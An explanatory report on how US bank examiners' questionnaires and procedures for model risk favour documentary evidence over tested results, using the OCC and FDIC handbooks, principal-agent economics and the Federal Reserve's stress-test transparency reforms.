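# How examiner questions and checklists come to define AI safety in practice

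## How a supervisory examination works

In a supervisory examination, government officials inspect a bank, insurer or other firm under their authority and report on its condition and risk management. Three federal agencies conduct most examinations of US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the remaining state-chartered banks.

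US law expects banks to operate safely and soundly, but examiners can't check this directly. They ask proxy questions instead, such as whether the bank has a policy, who approved it, and how last year's forecasts turned out. Bank staff learn which answers satisfy the examiner and prepare them for the next visit. Over the years, a firm can come to define safety mostly by these answers. Examinations have covered statistical models since at least 2000, when the OCC issued guidance on checking them. Insurance regulators and outside reviewers of advanced AI developers now ask similar questions, but bank examiners have examined models for longer, and many of their handbooks are public.

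### One examination from start to finish

Suppose the OCC is about to examine a national bank that uses a statistical model to decide which loan applications to approve. The bank knows the examiners are coming because federal law requires a full on-site examination, normally every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition. Regulators estimated in September 2026 that a new housing law could open the longer cycle to as many as 188 community banks, as Sanneh reported in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026).

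*Bank Supervision Process* (2018), the OCC's central handbook for examiners, sets out the steps. The examiner-in-charge starts from a supervisory strategy for the bank, reviews past findings and customer complaints, and asks management what has changed. A scope memo then assigns examiners to topics. If the memo leaves out the loan model, the team will probably not ask about it until a later cycle.

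Before the visit, the examiner-in-charge sends the bank a request letter listing the documents and data the team wants to see. For the loan model, these might include the bank's policy on models, its list of models in use and the latest test reports. Some of this material is sensitive, and in July 2026 the agencies said they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination data and make more use of alternatives such as on-site review, according to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026).

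On site, the team meets management to explain the scope, reads the documents and interviews the people who run the business. Examiners must reach a minimum set of conclusions in every cycle, which the OCC calls the core assessment. They can add expanded procedures for specialised activities. Verification procedures are the most searching checks. In these, examiners, or a third party that the bank hires on their instruction, confirm that assets exist or that financial records are reliable. The OCC uses verification mainly when there are serious problems, such as managers restricting access to the books or major control weaknesses that nobody has corrected. It also wants some periodic testing of transactions, even in low-risk areas.

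Where examiners do test, they usually take a sample. The OCC describes two ways to do this in a separate booklet. In judgmental sampling, the examiner picks the items that look most revealing. Statistical sampling lets the examiner estimate something about the whole group the sample came from. Five test reports chosen by judgment may well reveal a bad model, but the examiner cannot use them to estimate what share of the bank's models are bad.

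During the examination, managers hear preliminary conclusions and can respond or provide more documents. At the exit meeting, the examiner-in-charge presents the team's conclusions, asks for commitments to fix weaknesses and gives provisional ratings. The board of directors later receives a written report of examination. The ratings system is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each component and the bank as a whole are scored from 1 (best) to 5. Models have no score of their own, so a badly run loan model is reflected, if at all, in the score for management or for whatever it has damaged.

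When a bank must correct a weakness, examiners record it as a supervisory finding. The bank agencies call the common kind of finding a matter requiring attention. Examiners write it in five parts, which the OCC's internal manual *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) calls the Five Cs: the concern, its cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the corrective action, and management's commitment, with dates and the names of those responsible.

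When examiners follow up on a finding, they read the bank's paperwork, which can prove that management made the promised fix, and they separately establish whether the fix works. Under the 2018 handbook, a finding normally stayed open until the bank had also shown that the improvement would last. The agencies now consider this wait a distraction for boards, and in the 2026 manual the OCC tells examiners to close a finding once the bank has made the fix and they have confirmed that it works.

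### From statute to request list

The question about the loan model sits at the bottom of a hierarchy of documents. The top level is a statute, the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets the agencies act against any "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase Congress left undefined. The agencies' own regulations and standards come next, and they call for internal controls, information systems and internal audit. The third level is supervisory guidance, an agency's published statement of good practice, which is not itself law. Examination procedures then turn the guidance into written steps for examiners. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), for example, is a set of numbered procedures on models that cites both the safety-and-soundness standards and the guidance. The lowest level is the request letter, which one team writes for one bank.

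Congress votes on the statute and the public can comment on a proposed regulation, but nobody outside the agency comments on a request letter. Yet a bank's staff may go years without opening the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, while they receive a request letter every examination cycle. A bank may in principle answer that the guidance behind a question is not law, but it has had several reasons not to.

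A bank with a weak supervisory rating pays more for deposit insurance and has a harder time getting a merger approved. Under the FDIC's procedures, examiners consider what model weaknesses imply for the bank's CAMELS ratings. An examiner who finds a bank's answers about its models poor can lower the bank's management rating without alleging a breach of law.

Findings also cost banks money. In its analysis of a joint rule on findings with the FDIC (Federal Register, 2026), the OCC expected that issuing fewer of them would save the banks it supervises more than $100 million a year. The costs it listed were staff time, new technology and consultants at up to $1,200 an hour. The estimate is rough. The OCC conceded that a precise figure was difficult to produce, and it took the hourly rates from consulting firms' websites. But fewer findings would almost certainly save banks money, and a bank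 will usually write a policy if doing so avoids a finding.

Regulations make the report of examination and nearly all ratings confidential, so a bank that thinks a demand is unreasonable cannot publish it, and outsiders cannot see which answers examiners accepted. Even the OCC's manual on findings was internal until the agency published it in August 2026 (OCC, 2026). In the summer of 2026, the OCC and the FDIC proposed allowing disclosure without prior approval in certain circumstances (Morrison Foerster, *Monthly Deposits*, 2026). One commenter on the findings rule complained that regulatory decisions had moved from public rulemaking to private, bank-by-bank supervision.

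Banks can formally appeal an examiner's demands but rarely do. The OCC's *Bank Appeals Process* (2026), a proposal to reform the system, reports 11 appeals in 2024 among 1,040 supervised institutions. A bank's board must approve any appeal, and the disputed decision generally stays in force in the meantime. The OCC acknowledges that informal talks may settle most disputes, but it worries that banks don't appeal because they fear harming their relationship with the regulator. The figures are consistent with both explanations. The OCC's ombudsman already contacts each bank twice after its appeal is decided to ask about retaliation by examiners.

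The agencies have recently reduced some of this pressure. Under the joint rule, in force since 2 November 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners may issue a matter requiring attention on two grounds. One is an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to cause a loss to the deposit insurance fund. The other is an actual violation of banking law, and the agencies state that departing from guidelines is not such a violation. They want examiners to put material financial risk ahead of "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). A missing model policy on its own would now probably lead to no more than a "supervisory observation".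 The bank need not act on an observation, and examiners may not track whether it does, but they may use the facts behind it to support a rating. An examiner's question about the policy therefore still puts some pressure on the bank.

The dispute over the rule is partly about how much weight documents deserve as evidence. Opponents argued that weak policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. According to the Federal Register notice, opponents had not demonstrated this link, and the agencies' supervisory experience indicated the opposite. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop the new limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

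### Models and the 2011 guidance

For 15 years, examiners based their questions about models mainly on the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026.

The 2011 text defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. It has an input component, a processing component and a reporting component that puts the estimates into a form the business can use. The inputs may be partly expert judgment, as long as the output is a number. The loan model clearly qualifies because it turns applicants' details into an estimated chance of default.

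Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The Federal Reserve and OCC trace it to errors in a model's theory, data or code, and to the use of sound models in situations they weren't built for. For example, a bank might train its loan model on salaried borrowers and then apply it to the self-employed, a problem that checking the code would not reveal.

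The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who have the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. This happens mainly through a three-part validation, in which people independent of the developers check that the model works as intended.

1. Evaluation of conceptual soundness looks at design. Validators review the theory, the data and the choice of variables, and they test how the model behaves when inputs change.
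2. Ongoing monitoring begins once the model is in use. Staff check that data and code are still correct, compare the outputs with those of other models, and track how often users override the result. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs rebuilding.
3. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. In back-testing, its best-known form, the bank sets forecasts against real results from a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

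For the loan model, outcomes analysis would mean waiting to see which borrowers default and comparing the results with the model's predictions. This is often the slowest part of validation and can take years, so the agencies suggest early-warning measures in the meantime but insist that these do not replace back-testing.

The agencies wrote that validators' independence should be judged "by actions and outcomes" rather than by reporting lines alone. But the first measure the same passage gives for the quality of a bank's critical review is the "extent and clarity of documentation", ahead of the problems reviewers found and what management did about them. An examiner short of time could therefore follow the guidance and still spend most of the visit reading documents.

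### Three kinds of evidence

How much an examiner learns depends on how the question is put. Take the principle that a model should be robust, that is, it should continue to work when inputs are varied, unusual or hostile. The 2011 guidance covers much of this ground. It recommends sensitivity analysis, in which testers make small changes to the inputs and see whether the output jumps, and stress testing with extreme values to find the point at which the model stops being reliable. An examiner could turn the principle into any of these questions:

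- Does the bank have an approved policy that requires robustness testing of its loan model?
- What did the bank find when it ran the model on extreme inputs?
- What happens to the model's decisions when the examiner alters the income figures in 200 applications of the examiner's own choosing?

The bank could answer the first question with a policy and the minutes of the meeting that approved it. This kind of document evidence shows that a process exists. It takes little effort to produce or check, and it is useful because people can't repeat a test that was never written down. But the bank could answer the question perfectly even if its model fails on the first unusual application it receives.

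The second question calls for a firm-run test, which the bank carries out and reports itself. The model now has to perform a task, and it may perform badly. But the bank chooses the inputs, the pass mark and quite possibly which of several runs to report. For example, an "extreme" input might be a rise in unemployment no larger than in the last recession.

Only the third question produces an examiner-checked result, meaning one that the examiner, or someone acting for the examiner, runs or verifies. The bank cannot fully prepare the answer in advance. But the examiner needs access to the model, the skill to test it and days that the scope memo may not have allowed, and the test covers only the failures that the examiner thought to look for.

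A single document can provide several kinds of evidence. A validation report, for example, contains firm-run tests. An examiner who notes its date and signature has document evidence, and one who reads the results has evidence from a firm-run test. If the examiner asks for the data and repeats the calculation, the same report yields an examiner-checked result. A request letter that asks only for "the most recent validation report" does not specify which of these the examiner will do.

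In each of the cases that follow, it matters what principle the supervisor or reviewer started from, what questions came out of it, what evidence counted as an answer, and what the questions missed.

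## The questions US bank examiners asked about models

Two federal documents show in detail how examiners turned the 2011 guidance into questions. The OCC's 106-page booklet *Model Risk Management* (2021) was part of its handbook for examiners until the agency withdrew the booklet in April 2026. The FDIC's module of the same name, dated October 2025, has 36 numbered procedures in 11 pages.

The OCC prepared its booklet for its own examiners and applied it to community banks as well as large ones. The FDIC developed its first modules in 1997. In 2019 it added them to its public examination manual to make its examinations more transparent, according to regreport.info's *FDIC updates risk management module for examiners* (2019).

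It is unclear whether FDIC examiners still use the module on models. The agencies have replaced the model guidance that the module cites. The FDIC informed its banks of the change in a letter, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), which does not mention the module. The FDIC does not appear to have published any notice withdrawing or revising the module.

### The questionnaire

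The OCC's booklet covers the same material several times. It quotes the 2011 guidance in boxes, with the OCC's own commentary between them. About 30 pages of examination procedures follow, and then a questionnaire. A reader can therefore follow one sentence of the guidance through to the questionnaire and see how its wording changes.

The questionnaire has 114 numbered questions in 12 groups, many of them with sub-questions. The group on policies and procedures is a single question with more than 50 parts, nearly all of them about whether the bank's written policy covers some topic. Beside each question are three columns, headed "Yes/no", "Document references" and "Comments". For the loan model, an examiner might fill in one line like this (the entries are invented, but the question and headings are the OCC's):

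| Question | Yes/no | Document references | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14. Does model testing include … demonstrating that the model is robust and stable? | Yes | Validation report, section 6 | Tested every year |

The form has a column for documents but none for results. Suppose the bank's validators raised and lowered applicants' incomes by 5%, saw few decisions change, and wrote this up in section 6. The examiner can enter "Yes" after finding section 6, without asking why the validators stopped at 5%. It is also unclear what to enter if the model failed its tests, since the answer is "Yes" if the question is about whether the bank tested for robustness and "No" if it is about whether the model is robust.

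The OCC warns that negative answers may point to higher risk, so "yes" is normally the good answer. The one exception is a question about whether validators have any responsibility for developing or using the model, and any stake in its passing. A "yes" to that question would mean the bank's validators aren't independent.

A yes/no form works well for some of these questions, such as whether the bank logs changes to a model's code, where the log itself is good evidence. The OCC says such questionnaires cover standard controls that protect a bank's assets and records day to day. Robustness is harder to capture with a yes/no question because it comes in degrees and depends on which inputs the testers try.

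### Robustness

Under the 2011 guidance, testing a model includes demonstrating that it is robust and stable, trying scenarios outside the range of ordinary expectations, and finding the situations in which it performs poorly. The OCC's commentary on that passage shifts the focus from the model to the bank, telling examiners to determine whether the bank has appropriate policies, standards, processes and controls for testing. The examination procedures repeat this instruction and then list what the testing should do, including demonstrating robustness, and the questionnaire turns that list into boxes to tick.

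The shift is not complete. Under the OCC's procedures on validation, examiners consider whether the bank varies several inputs at once, tries extreme values and repeats the tests periodically. They also evaluate how managers use the results. To do that properly, an examiner would have to read the results. The matching item on the questionnaire covers only whether management has a plan for using them.

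The FDIC's module does not use the word "robust", and it deals with robustness mainly in procedure 32, on testing. Examiners may consider whether the bank's tests show how small changes in inputs affect outputs, and whether the bank changes several inputs together. The procedure does not mention extreme values. Examiners may also consider whether results fall within error tolerances, but the bank sets those tolerances in its own policies. If tests show that a model is unstable, the examiner considers whether the bank has recorded the conditions under which this happens as a limitation.

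Neither agency asks about hostile inputs. Suppose a loan broker works out that the model gives heavy weight to time in the current job, and coaches applicants to overstate it. Each false application would contain an ordinary figure, such as six years instead of two, so a test with extreme values would not reveal the problem. Comparing predictions with actual defaults might reveal it, but only after the bank had made the loans.

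### Independent challenge

Under the 2011 guidance, an examiner can check whether validators have the influence that effective challenge requires by looking for "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use. For example, the examiner could take ten validation reports, list the validators' objections and see what the developers did about each one.

Examiners using the OCC's form ask whether the board and management encourage challenge, whether validators have the right skills, and whether validators' pay depends on the quality of their reviews. These are reasonable things to look for, and they ought to lead a bank to change models when validators object. But a bank could have all of them and still never change a model for that reason, and no question on the form calls for an example of such a change.

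The questionnaire also changes one word of the guidance. The guidance says validators should have explicit authority to "elevate" their findings, which means taking them to more senior people. The questionnaire has "evaluate" instead, so the examiner asks whether validators may evaluate their own findings, which any bank would allow. This is probably a slip, although the same wording appears in one of the examination procedures. Other passages in the booklet do cover escalation.

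The OCC also gave documentation a firmer role. The 2011 guidance listed it first among three measures by which the quality of critical review "could be determined", and the OCC's later commentary described the same three as what examiners "generally evaluate".

The FDIC's procedures on challenge are more pointed, and seem to come from people who had seen challenge fail. Examiners determine whether validators have an incentive to withhold findings, and whether anyone has lowered the severity of a finding so that a model can pass. They check whether a model that failed validation is still in use and, if so, why. They may also consider whether the bank's culture puts undue pressure on validators to pass models. In a footnote, the FDIC calls it a fundamental control that developers and business lines may not write or alter the scope of a validation.

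A bank would find it harder to prepare reassuring paperwork on these points, but an examiner can still settle most of them by reading documents. To assess validators' skills, for instance, the FDIC suggests reading their résumés and the contracts of outside firms.

### Understanding the model

Under the 2011 guidance, a model's documentation should allow people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. The OCC repeated this standard almost unchanged in its procedures and questionnaire. An examiner could test it by asking a colleague to explain a refusal from the loan model's documentation, but the form requires only a yes and a reference to a document.

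An even broader planning question is whether senior management understands the purpose of models, their limitations and "how models work", and a bank is very unlikely to answer no.

For AI, the OCC's main concern was explainability, which it defined as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand how an AI system reaches decisions and what the decisions are. The OCC wrote that the theory and logic of some AI models may not be transparent, so validators may struggle to judge whether the design is sound. It wanted a "thorough understanding" of how a model reached its conclusions when banks used it for significant decisions such as granting credit.

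The questionnaire is much less demanding. Its question is "Does management consider transparency and explainability for the use of complex models?" A bank could consider explainability, conclude that its loan model had very little, and truthfully answer yes.

Only three other entries on the form refer to AI by name:

- whether policies set standards for documenting the conceptual understanding of models, including AI approaches;
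- whether policies cover how often and how thoroughly the bank validates models, including AI models whose algorithms and parameters change frequently as new data arrive;
- whether the bank's method of rating model risk takes explainability into account for AI models.

The entry on changing parameters addresses a real technical problem, since a validation report describes the model as it was on the day of the test. But the entry requires the examiner to check only what the policy covers, not how far the model has changed since its last validation.

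The FDIC's module, which is four years newer, does not mention AI. Its most direct check on understanding is procedure 17, in which examiners determine whether a model's coefficients are intuitive and point in the expected direction. A coefficient is the weight that a statistical model gives to one variable. If the loan model treats a higher income as a sign of likely default, something has probably gone wrong, and an examiner can see this quickly. The check works much less well for a large neural network, whose individual weights have no such meaning. The FDIC notes only that not all models have coefficients.

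Honesty barely comes up in either document. The OCC lists chatbots among banks' uses of AI, but it doesn't ask whether a chatbot gives customers true answers or indicates when it lacks the information to answer. The closest item is in the OCC's list of sound practices for AI, which includes effective processes to validate that AI gives "sound, fair, and unbiased results", but the OCC did not include that item in the questionnaire.

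The omission is understandable because most models in 2021 produced numbers, but a numerical estimate can also be more precise than the evidence supports. The 2011 guidance recommends giving a range of outputs, where possible, to signal uncertainty and avoid "spurious precision". The only related question on the form is whether reports to the board and management clearly explain a model's assumptions and limitations.

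### The evidence that each FDIC procedure needs

The FDIC's module is short enough to go through procedure by procedure. The FDIC does not sort its procedures by the evidence they require, so the classification below is this report's own, and another reader might place several of them differently. It uses the three kinds of evidence described earlier and places each procedure by the least evidence that would satisfy it, assuming the examiner carries out its main instruction in good faith.

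- *Documents* are enough if the examiner can finish by reading papers about what the bank does, or hearing managers describe it, without looking at any result from a model.
- A *firm-run test* is necessary if the examiner has to look at figures or findings that the bank obtained by building, running or validating a model.
- An *examiner-checked result* is necessary if the examiner has to run a test or independently verify the bank's data or results.

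The FDIC introduces many details with "may include" or "consider". An examiner can leave these details out and still follow the instruction, so they do not raise a procedure's level.

| Part of the module | Documents are enough | Firm-run test necessary | Examiner-checked result necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary review | 1, 2 | – | – |
| Policies and procedures | 3 | – | – |
| Identification and inventory | 4, 5 | – | – |
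| Vendor models | 6, 7 | – | – |
| Model development | 8, 9, 10 | – | – |
| Data | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | – | – |
| Variables and coefficients | 16 | 17, 18, 19 | – |
| Validation | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 27, 28 | 26 | – |
| Ongoing monitoring | 29, 30 | – | – |
| Change control | 31 | – | – |
| Testing | – | 32 | – |
| Audit | 33, 34, 35 | – | – |
| Oversight and governance | 36 | – | – |
| **Total** | **31** | **5** | **0** |

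By this rule, an examiner could complete 31 of the 36 procedures using documents alone. The other five require the examiner to look at results the bank produced, and none strictly requires the examiner to produce or verify a result.

The zero is the most debatable figure because of procedure 26, in which examiners determine whether they "identified any critical findings that validators did not". The bank cannot answer this for them. But the FDIC doesn't tell examiners to rerun or retest anything, so an examiner could answer no after comparing the validation results with the model's documentation and noticing nothing missing. The procedure is therefore in the firm-run column, but it would be fair to call it examiner-checked, because it makes the examiner a check on the validators.

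Procedure 3 is similarly hard to classify. It concerns policies, but it also requires examiners to review a sample to see whether the bank follows them. The examiner does perform a real check, but the procedure is in the documents column because the sample can consist entirely of files. If the policy requires an annual validation and the files contain one for each year, the bank passes, whatever the results were.

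Three other procedures could be reclassified from documents to firm-run tests. Under procedure 9, examiners consider whether a model's limitations are so severe that it is conceptually unsound. This is perhaps the hardest judgment in the module, but the bank's own list of limitations would be enough to make it. Procedure 24 requires validation reports to be complete and reflect effective challenge, and a careful examiner would want to see test results before agreeing that they do. Under procedure 29, examiners judge whether the framework for ongoing monitoring is sufficient, which is easier with some monitoring results.

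Procedures 17 and 32 may not require test results. The coefficients in procedure 17 come from fitting the model to data, so they are not test results in the ordinary sense. Most of the points listed under procedure 32 concern how the bank chooses its tests and who reviews them, so a lenient examiner might accept a test plan alone.

If all five doubtful cases move up, documents would be enough for 27 of the 36 procedures, seven would need tests run by the firm, and two would need results checked by an examiner. If procedures 17 and 32 move down instead, the counts are 33, three and none. Either way, documents would be enough for at least three-quarters of the procedures.

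Counting procedures this way gives each one equal weight, but examiners might spend three days on the test results in procedure 18 and ten minutes on procedure 21, which covers whether internal and external validators use the same templates. The FDIC nevertheless gives them much more guidance on paperwork than on test results. Procedure 3, on policies, has most of a page of detailed points, while procedure 18, on whether test results support using the model, is one sentence. An examiner without statistical training would know what a good policy looks like but have little idea how to judge a test result.

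### How far examiners could go beyond the documents

Neither agency meant its examiners to work through every item. The OCC's model procedures were additions to the core assessment, and examiners decided which of them to use. "Seldom will every objective or step of the expanded procedures be necessary," the OCC wrote, and it also left the use of the questionnaire to the examiner. The FDIC tells examiners to complete only the relevant procedures. It says examiners should not criticise a bank with low model risk and limited model use for failing to address every point, particularly if the gap causes no weakness.

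Examiners can choose which steps to perform, so one with two days could skip the templates and résumés and spend the time on validation results, or do the reverse, and still be following instructions. Banks may also have read the lists more strictly than the agencies intended. In an October 2025 bulletin "underscoring flexibility" for community banks, the OCC said they could fit the frequency and nature of validation to their own risks. This suggests that some small banks or examiners had been treating the booklet's steps as mandatory.

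The OCC also warns in its booklet that validation reports "should not be taken at face value". The warning is about reports supplied by companies that sell models, and is mainly for bank managers, who should find out what the validator was unable to examine. The reasoning applies just as well to an examiner reading a report from the bank's own validators, because they are also checking the work of an organisation that pays them.

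The OCC's questionnaire made the 2011 guidance stricter for models that banks buy from vendors. The guidance expects vendors to supply appropriate results showing that their product works. The questionnaire requires detailed results from running the model on the bank's own data, which would reveal a credit model that works well on a national sample but badly on the bank's customers. When vendors keep their code secret, as they often do, the guidance tells banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models, which show how the model behaves.

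In places, the booklet also directs examiners to outcomes. When they judge how much risk a bank's models create, they consider whether outputs are accurate and how much the bank has lost through weak modelling. They also review back-testing, although the OCC conceded that this may be impossible for many models that look for suspicious activity. If serious concerns remain at the end, examiners expand the examination with verification procedures.

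The Risk Analysis Division in the OCC's Economics Department could do more technical work, and the booklet suggests involving it in some model examinations. The supervisory office and the department decided case by case whether the division's specialists would take part and what they would do. Examiners could therefore check a result themselves in any examination of models, but only if someone asked for this during planning. Because reports of examination are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often anyone asked.

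Questions that documents can answer now carry less weight because of the OCC and FDIC's joint rule on findings. A gap under most of the 31 document procedures, such as a missing template or an out-of-date inventory, would now be unlikely to justify a matter requiring attention on its own. A test showing that the loan model badly underestimates defaults still could, because the bank may lose money on the loans. But examiners need test results to make that case, and the FDIC's module gives them the least guidance on how to judge results.

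## Why firms put effort into what examiners can check

An examiner could complete most of the FDIC's procedures on models by reading documents. Good records make a bank's loan model easier to test, so the bank may test it more. But the people who write the records are often the same people who would run the tests, and their time is limited, so record-keeping may also take time away from testing. Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, often using schoolteachers as the example.

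### Rewarding the task that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. One of their main examples is a plan to pay teachers according to students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Supporters of such plans expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach what was on the test and neglect everything else. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

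In the usual economic model of the time, a worker had one task, and pay affected only how hard the person worked. When a worker has several tasks, pay also affects how the person divides their time. If two tasks compete for that time and the employer can measure only the first, the employer can encourage the second only by paying less for the first.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without some of that attention, and that an hour spent on speed is as burdensome to the contractor as an hour spent on care. They prove that the best contract is then a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would draw all the contractor's effort to speed. They also assume that the contractor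 will do some careful work without a bonus, because people enjoy working up to a point.

Their evidence comes from pay and employment. They cite studies in which electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when individual performance was hard to measure. They also cite fast-food chains, where a franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus. These patterns fit the theory, but none of the workers answered to a government examiner.

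### A bank with two tasks

A simplified version of the model shows what could happen at a bank. The staff who look after the loan model do two kinds of work, documentation (*d*) and robustness work (*r*), such as trying the model on unusual applications. The examiner sees the documentation and rewards each unit of it by an amount *w*, through better ratings and fewer findings. Nobody outside the bank rewards the robustness work. The bank still has its own reasons to do it, worth *m* per unit, because a model that fails on unusual applicants loses money. The bank chooses *d* and *r* to maximise:

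*wd* + *mr* − ½(*d*² + *r*² + 2γ*dr*)

The first two terms are the benefits and the rest is the cost. The squares mean that each extra unit of either task costs more than the last. Each unit of documentation adds γ (gamma), a number between −1 and 1, to the cost of an extra unit of robustness work. γ is positive if the tasks compete for the same staff and negative if good records make tests cheaper to run.

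The bank does best when one more unit of each task costs exactly what it brings in, so that *w* = *d* + γ*r* and *m* = *r* + γ*d*. Solving the two equations gives:

*r* = (*m* − γ*w*) / (1 − γ²)

*d* = (*w* − γ*m*) / (1 − γ²)

The table sets *m* at 1 and doubles the examiner's reward for documentation, first with competing tasks and then with tasks that help each other.

| How the tasks interact | Reward *w* | Documentation *d* | Robustness work *r* |
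|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (γ = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| They compete (γ = 0.5) | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| They help each other (γ = −0.5) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| They help each other (γ = −0.5) | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

At the bank where the tasks compete, doubling the reward triples the documentation and ends the robustness work. At the bank where each task makes the other easier, robustness work rises by a third. Documentation improves at both, so an examiner who reads only documents would conclude that both banks had become safer.

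The size of γ matters as well as its sign. At γ = 0.1, doubling the reward reduces robustness work only from 0.91 to 0.81, which a supervisor might accept in return for better records.

The sign of γ still decides the result even when a bank gains nothing from more documentation after getting a "yes" on a questionnaire. If the bank must produce a fixed amount of documentation *D*, it chooses robustness work *r* = *m* − γ*D*, so a longer list of required documents reduces robustness work when γ is positive and increases it when γ is negative.

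The dispute over checklists is therefore largely about the sign of γ, an empirical question. The sign probably differs between documents. A log of code changes, or a stored copy of the data used to build the model, saves a tester days of work, while a second template for the same validation report just takes time. Outsiders would find it hard to estimate γ for banks, because this requires comparing what examiners demanded with how much testing each bank did, and examination reports are confidential.

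A supervisor needs some idea of γ to tell whether to ask for more documentation or less. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, applied to this example and ignoring measurement error, the best reward equals the value of a unit of documentation minus γ times the value of a unit of robustness work. If each unit is worth 2 to the public, beyond what the bank gains, the best reward is 1 when γ is 0.5 and 3 when γ is −0.5.

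Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider ways to protect the unmeasured task without changing the reward. One is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A bank could give documentation and testing to separate teams, although the teams would still compete for budget. Another is to restrict what people may do when their performance is hard to measure. By the same reasoning, a supervisor could limit an untested loan model to small loans without first measuring how robust it is.

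A supervisor could also start measuring robustness directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay workers by the piece often also monitor quality carefully. The equivalent in a bank examination is a result that the examiner checks.

### When to announce what a test covers

A bank's response also depends on whether it knows the examiner's questions in advance. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) approaches the same problem in schools by comparing tests with police speed patrols.

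Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road. Speeding saves a driver $2 worth of time per mile, but the driver is fined $10 for each watched mile on which they speed. If the patrols are secret, the expected fine is $1 a mile, so the driver speeds everywhere. Announcing the locations works better, because the driver then slows down on those 10 miles. If the fine is $30 instead, secret patrols bring the expected fine to $3 a mile, and the driver obeys the limit on all 100 miles. Announcing the locations would then be a mistake, because the driver would speed on the other 90.

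Announcing what will be checked therefore works best when compliance is expensive compared with the expected penalty. Lazear concludes that schools should tell students who find learning difficult exactly what a test requires, while a vaguer standard works better for more able students.

A community bank with two people working on models is the closest match among banks to the struggling student. It cannot prepare for every possible question, but a published list at least gets it to do what is listed. The OCC used the same booklet for large banks, which have the resources to test their models much more broadly. The list also shows them what they can safely leave out.

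OCC examiners chose among the booklet's steps, so banks knew all the possible questions but not which ones they would face. That gave banks a reason to prepare for everything on the list and nothing outside it, and the list did not include tests with hostile inputs. The request letter reveals much of the selection before the visit. A bank that receives one may have time to tidy up a policy, but not to collect a year of missing monitoring results.

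The OCC and FDIC's joint rule on findings has reduced the penalties for missing documents. In the speeding example, a lower fine makes secret patrols useless, while announced ones still work. If the same is true of banks, surprise questions about paperwork will now achieve less, and examiners would do better to save them for failures that still carry a serious penalty.

A supervisor short of specialists could also concentrate them on a few firms. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that police can sometimes minimise crime through short, random periods of intense surveillance. Similarly, the OCC could have its economists thoroughly retest loan models at a few randomly chosen banks instead of reviewing every bank lightly. The policing model does not show whether this would work for banks, which are inspected far less often than drivers and remember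 each inspection.

### The Federal Reserve's stress-test models

The Federal Reserve has had to decide how much of its annual stress test of large banks to announce. It takes data from banks with at least $100 billion in assets, imagines a severe recession, and uses its own 21 models to project each bank's revenues and losses over nine quarters. The further a bank's capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) falls in the projection, the more capital it must hold. The Federal Reserve runs the test, so this is close to an examiner-checked result, although the banks supply the data.

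For years the Federal Reserve published an outline of its stress test models but not all the equations. Bank groups sued in December 2024. They complained that opaque models had produced volatile and sometimes unjust results (Hintze, 2026). In November 2025 the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients every year, and to invite public comment on the recession scenarios and any important change to the models.

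The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on 30 September 2026. In *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, Campbell (2026) reports that the vote was 6–1.

In the proposal, the Federal Reserve described how publication could weaken the test. Banks could more easily arrange their business to minimise the capital requirement, and risks could build up wherever the models account for them poorly. Banks might also rely on the official models and neglect their own, so that they all miss the same dangers, a problem the Fed calls "model monoculture". The models would also take longer to update. As an example of a stale stress model, the Fed cited a study of the test that regulators had used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008. It still judged that the benefits justified the drawbacks, though it compared them only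 qualitatively. It expected publication to increase trust, bring in useful outside criticism and help banks plan.

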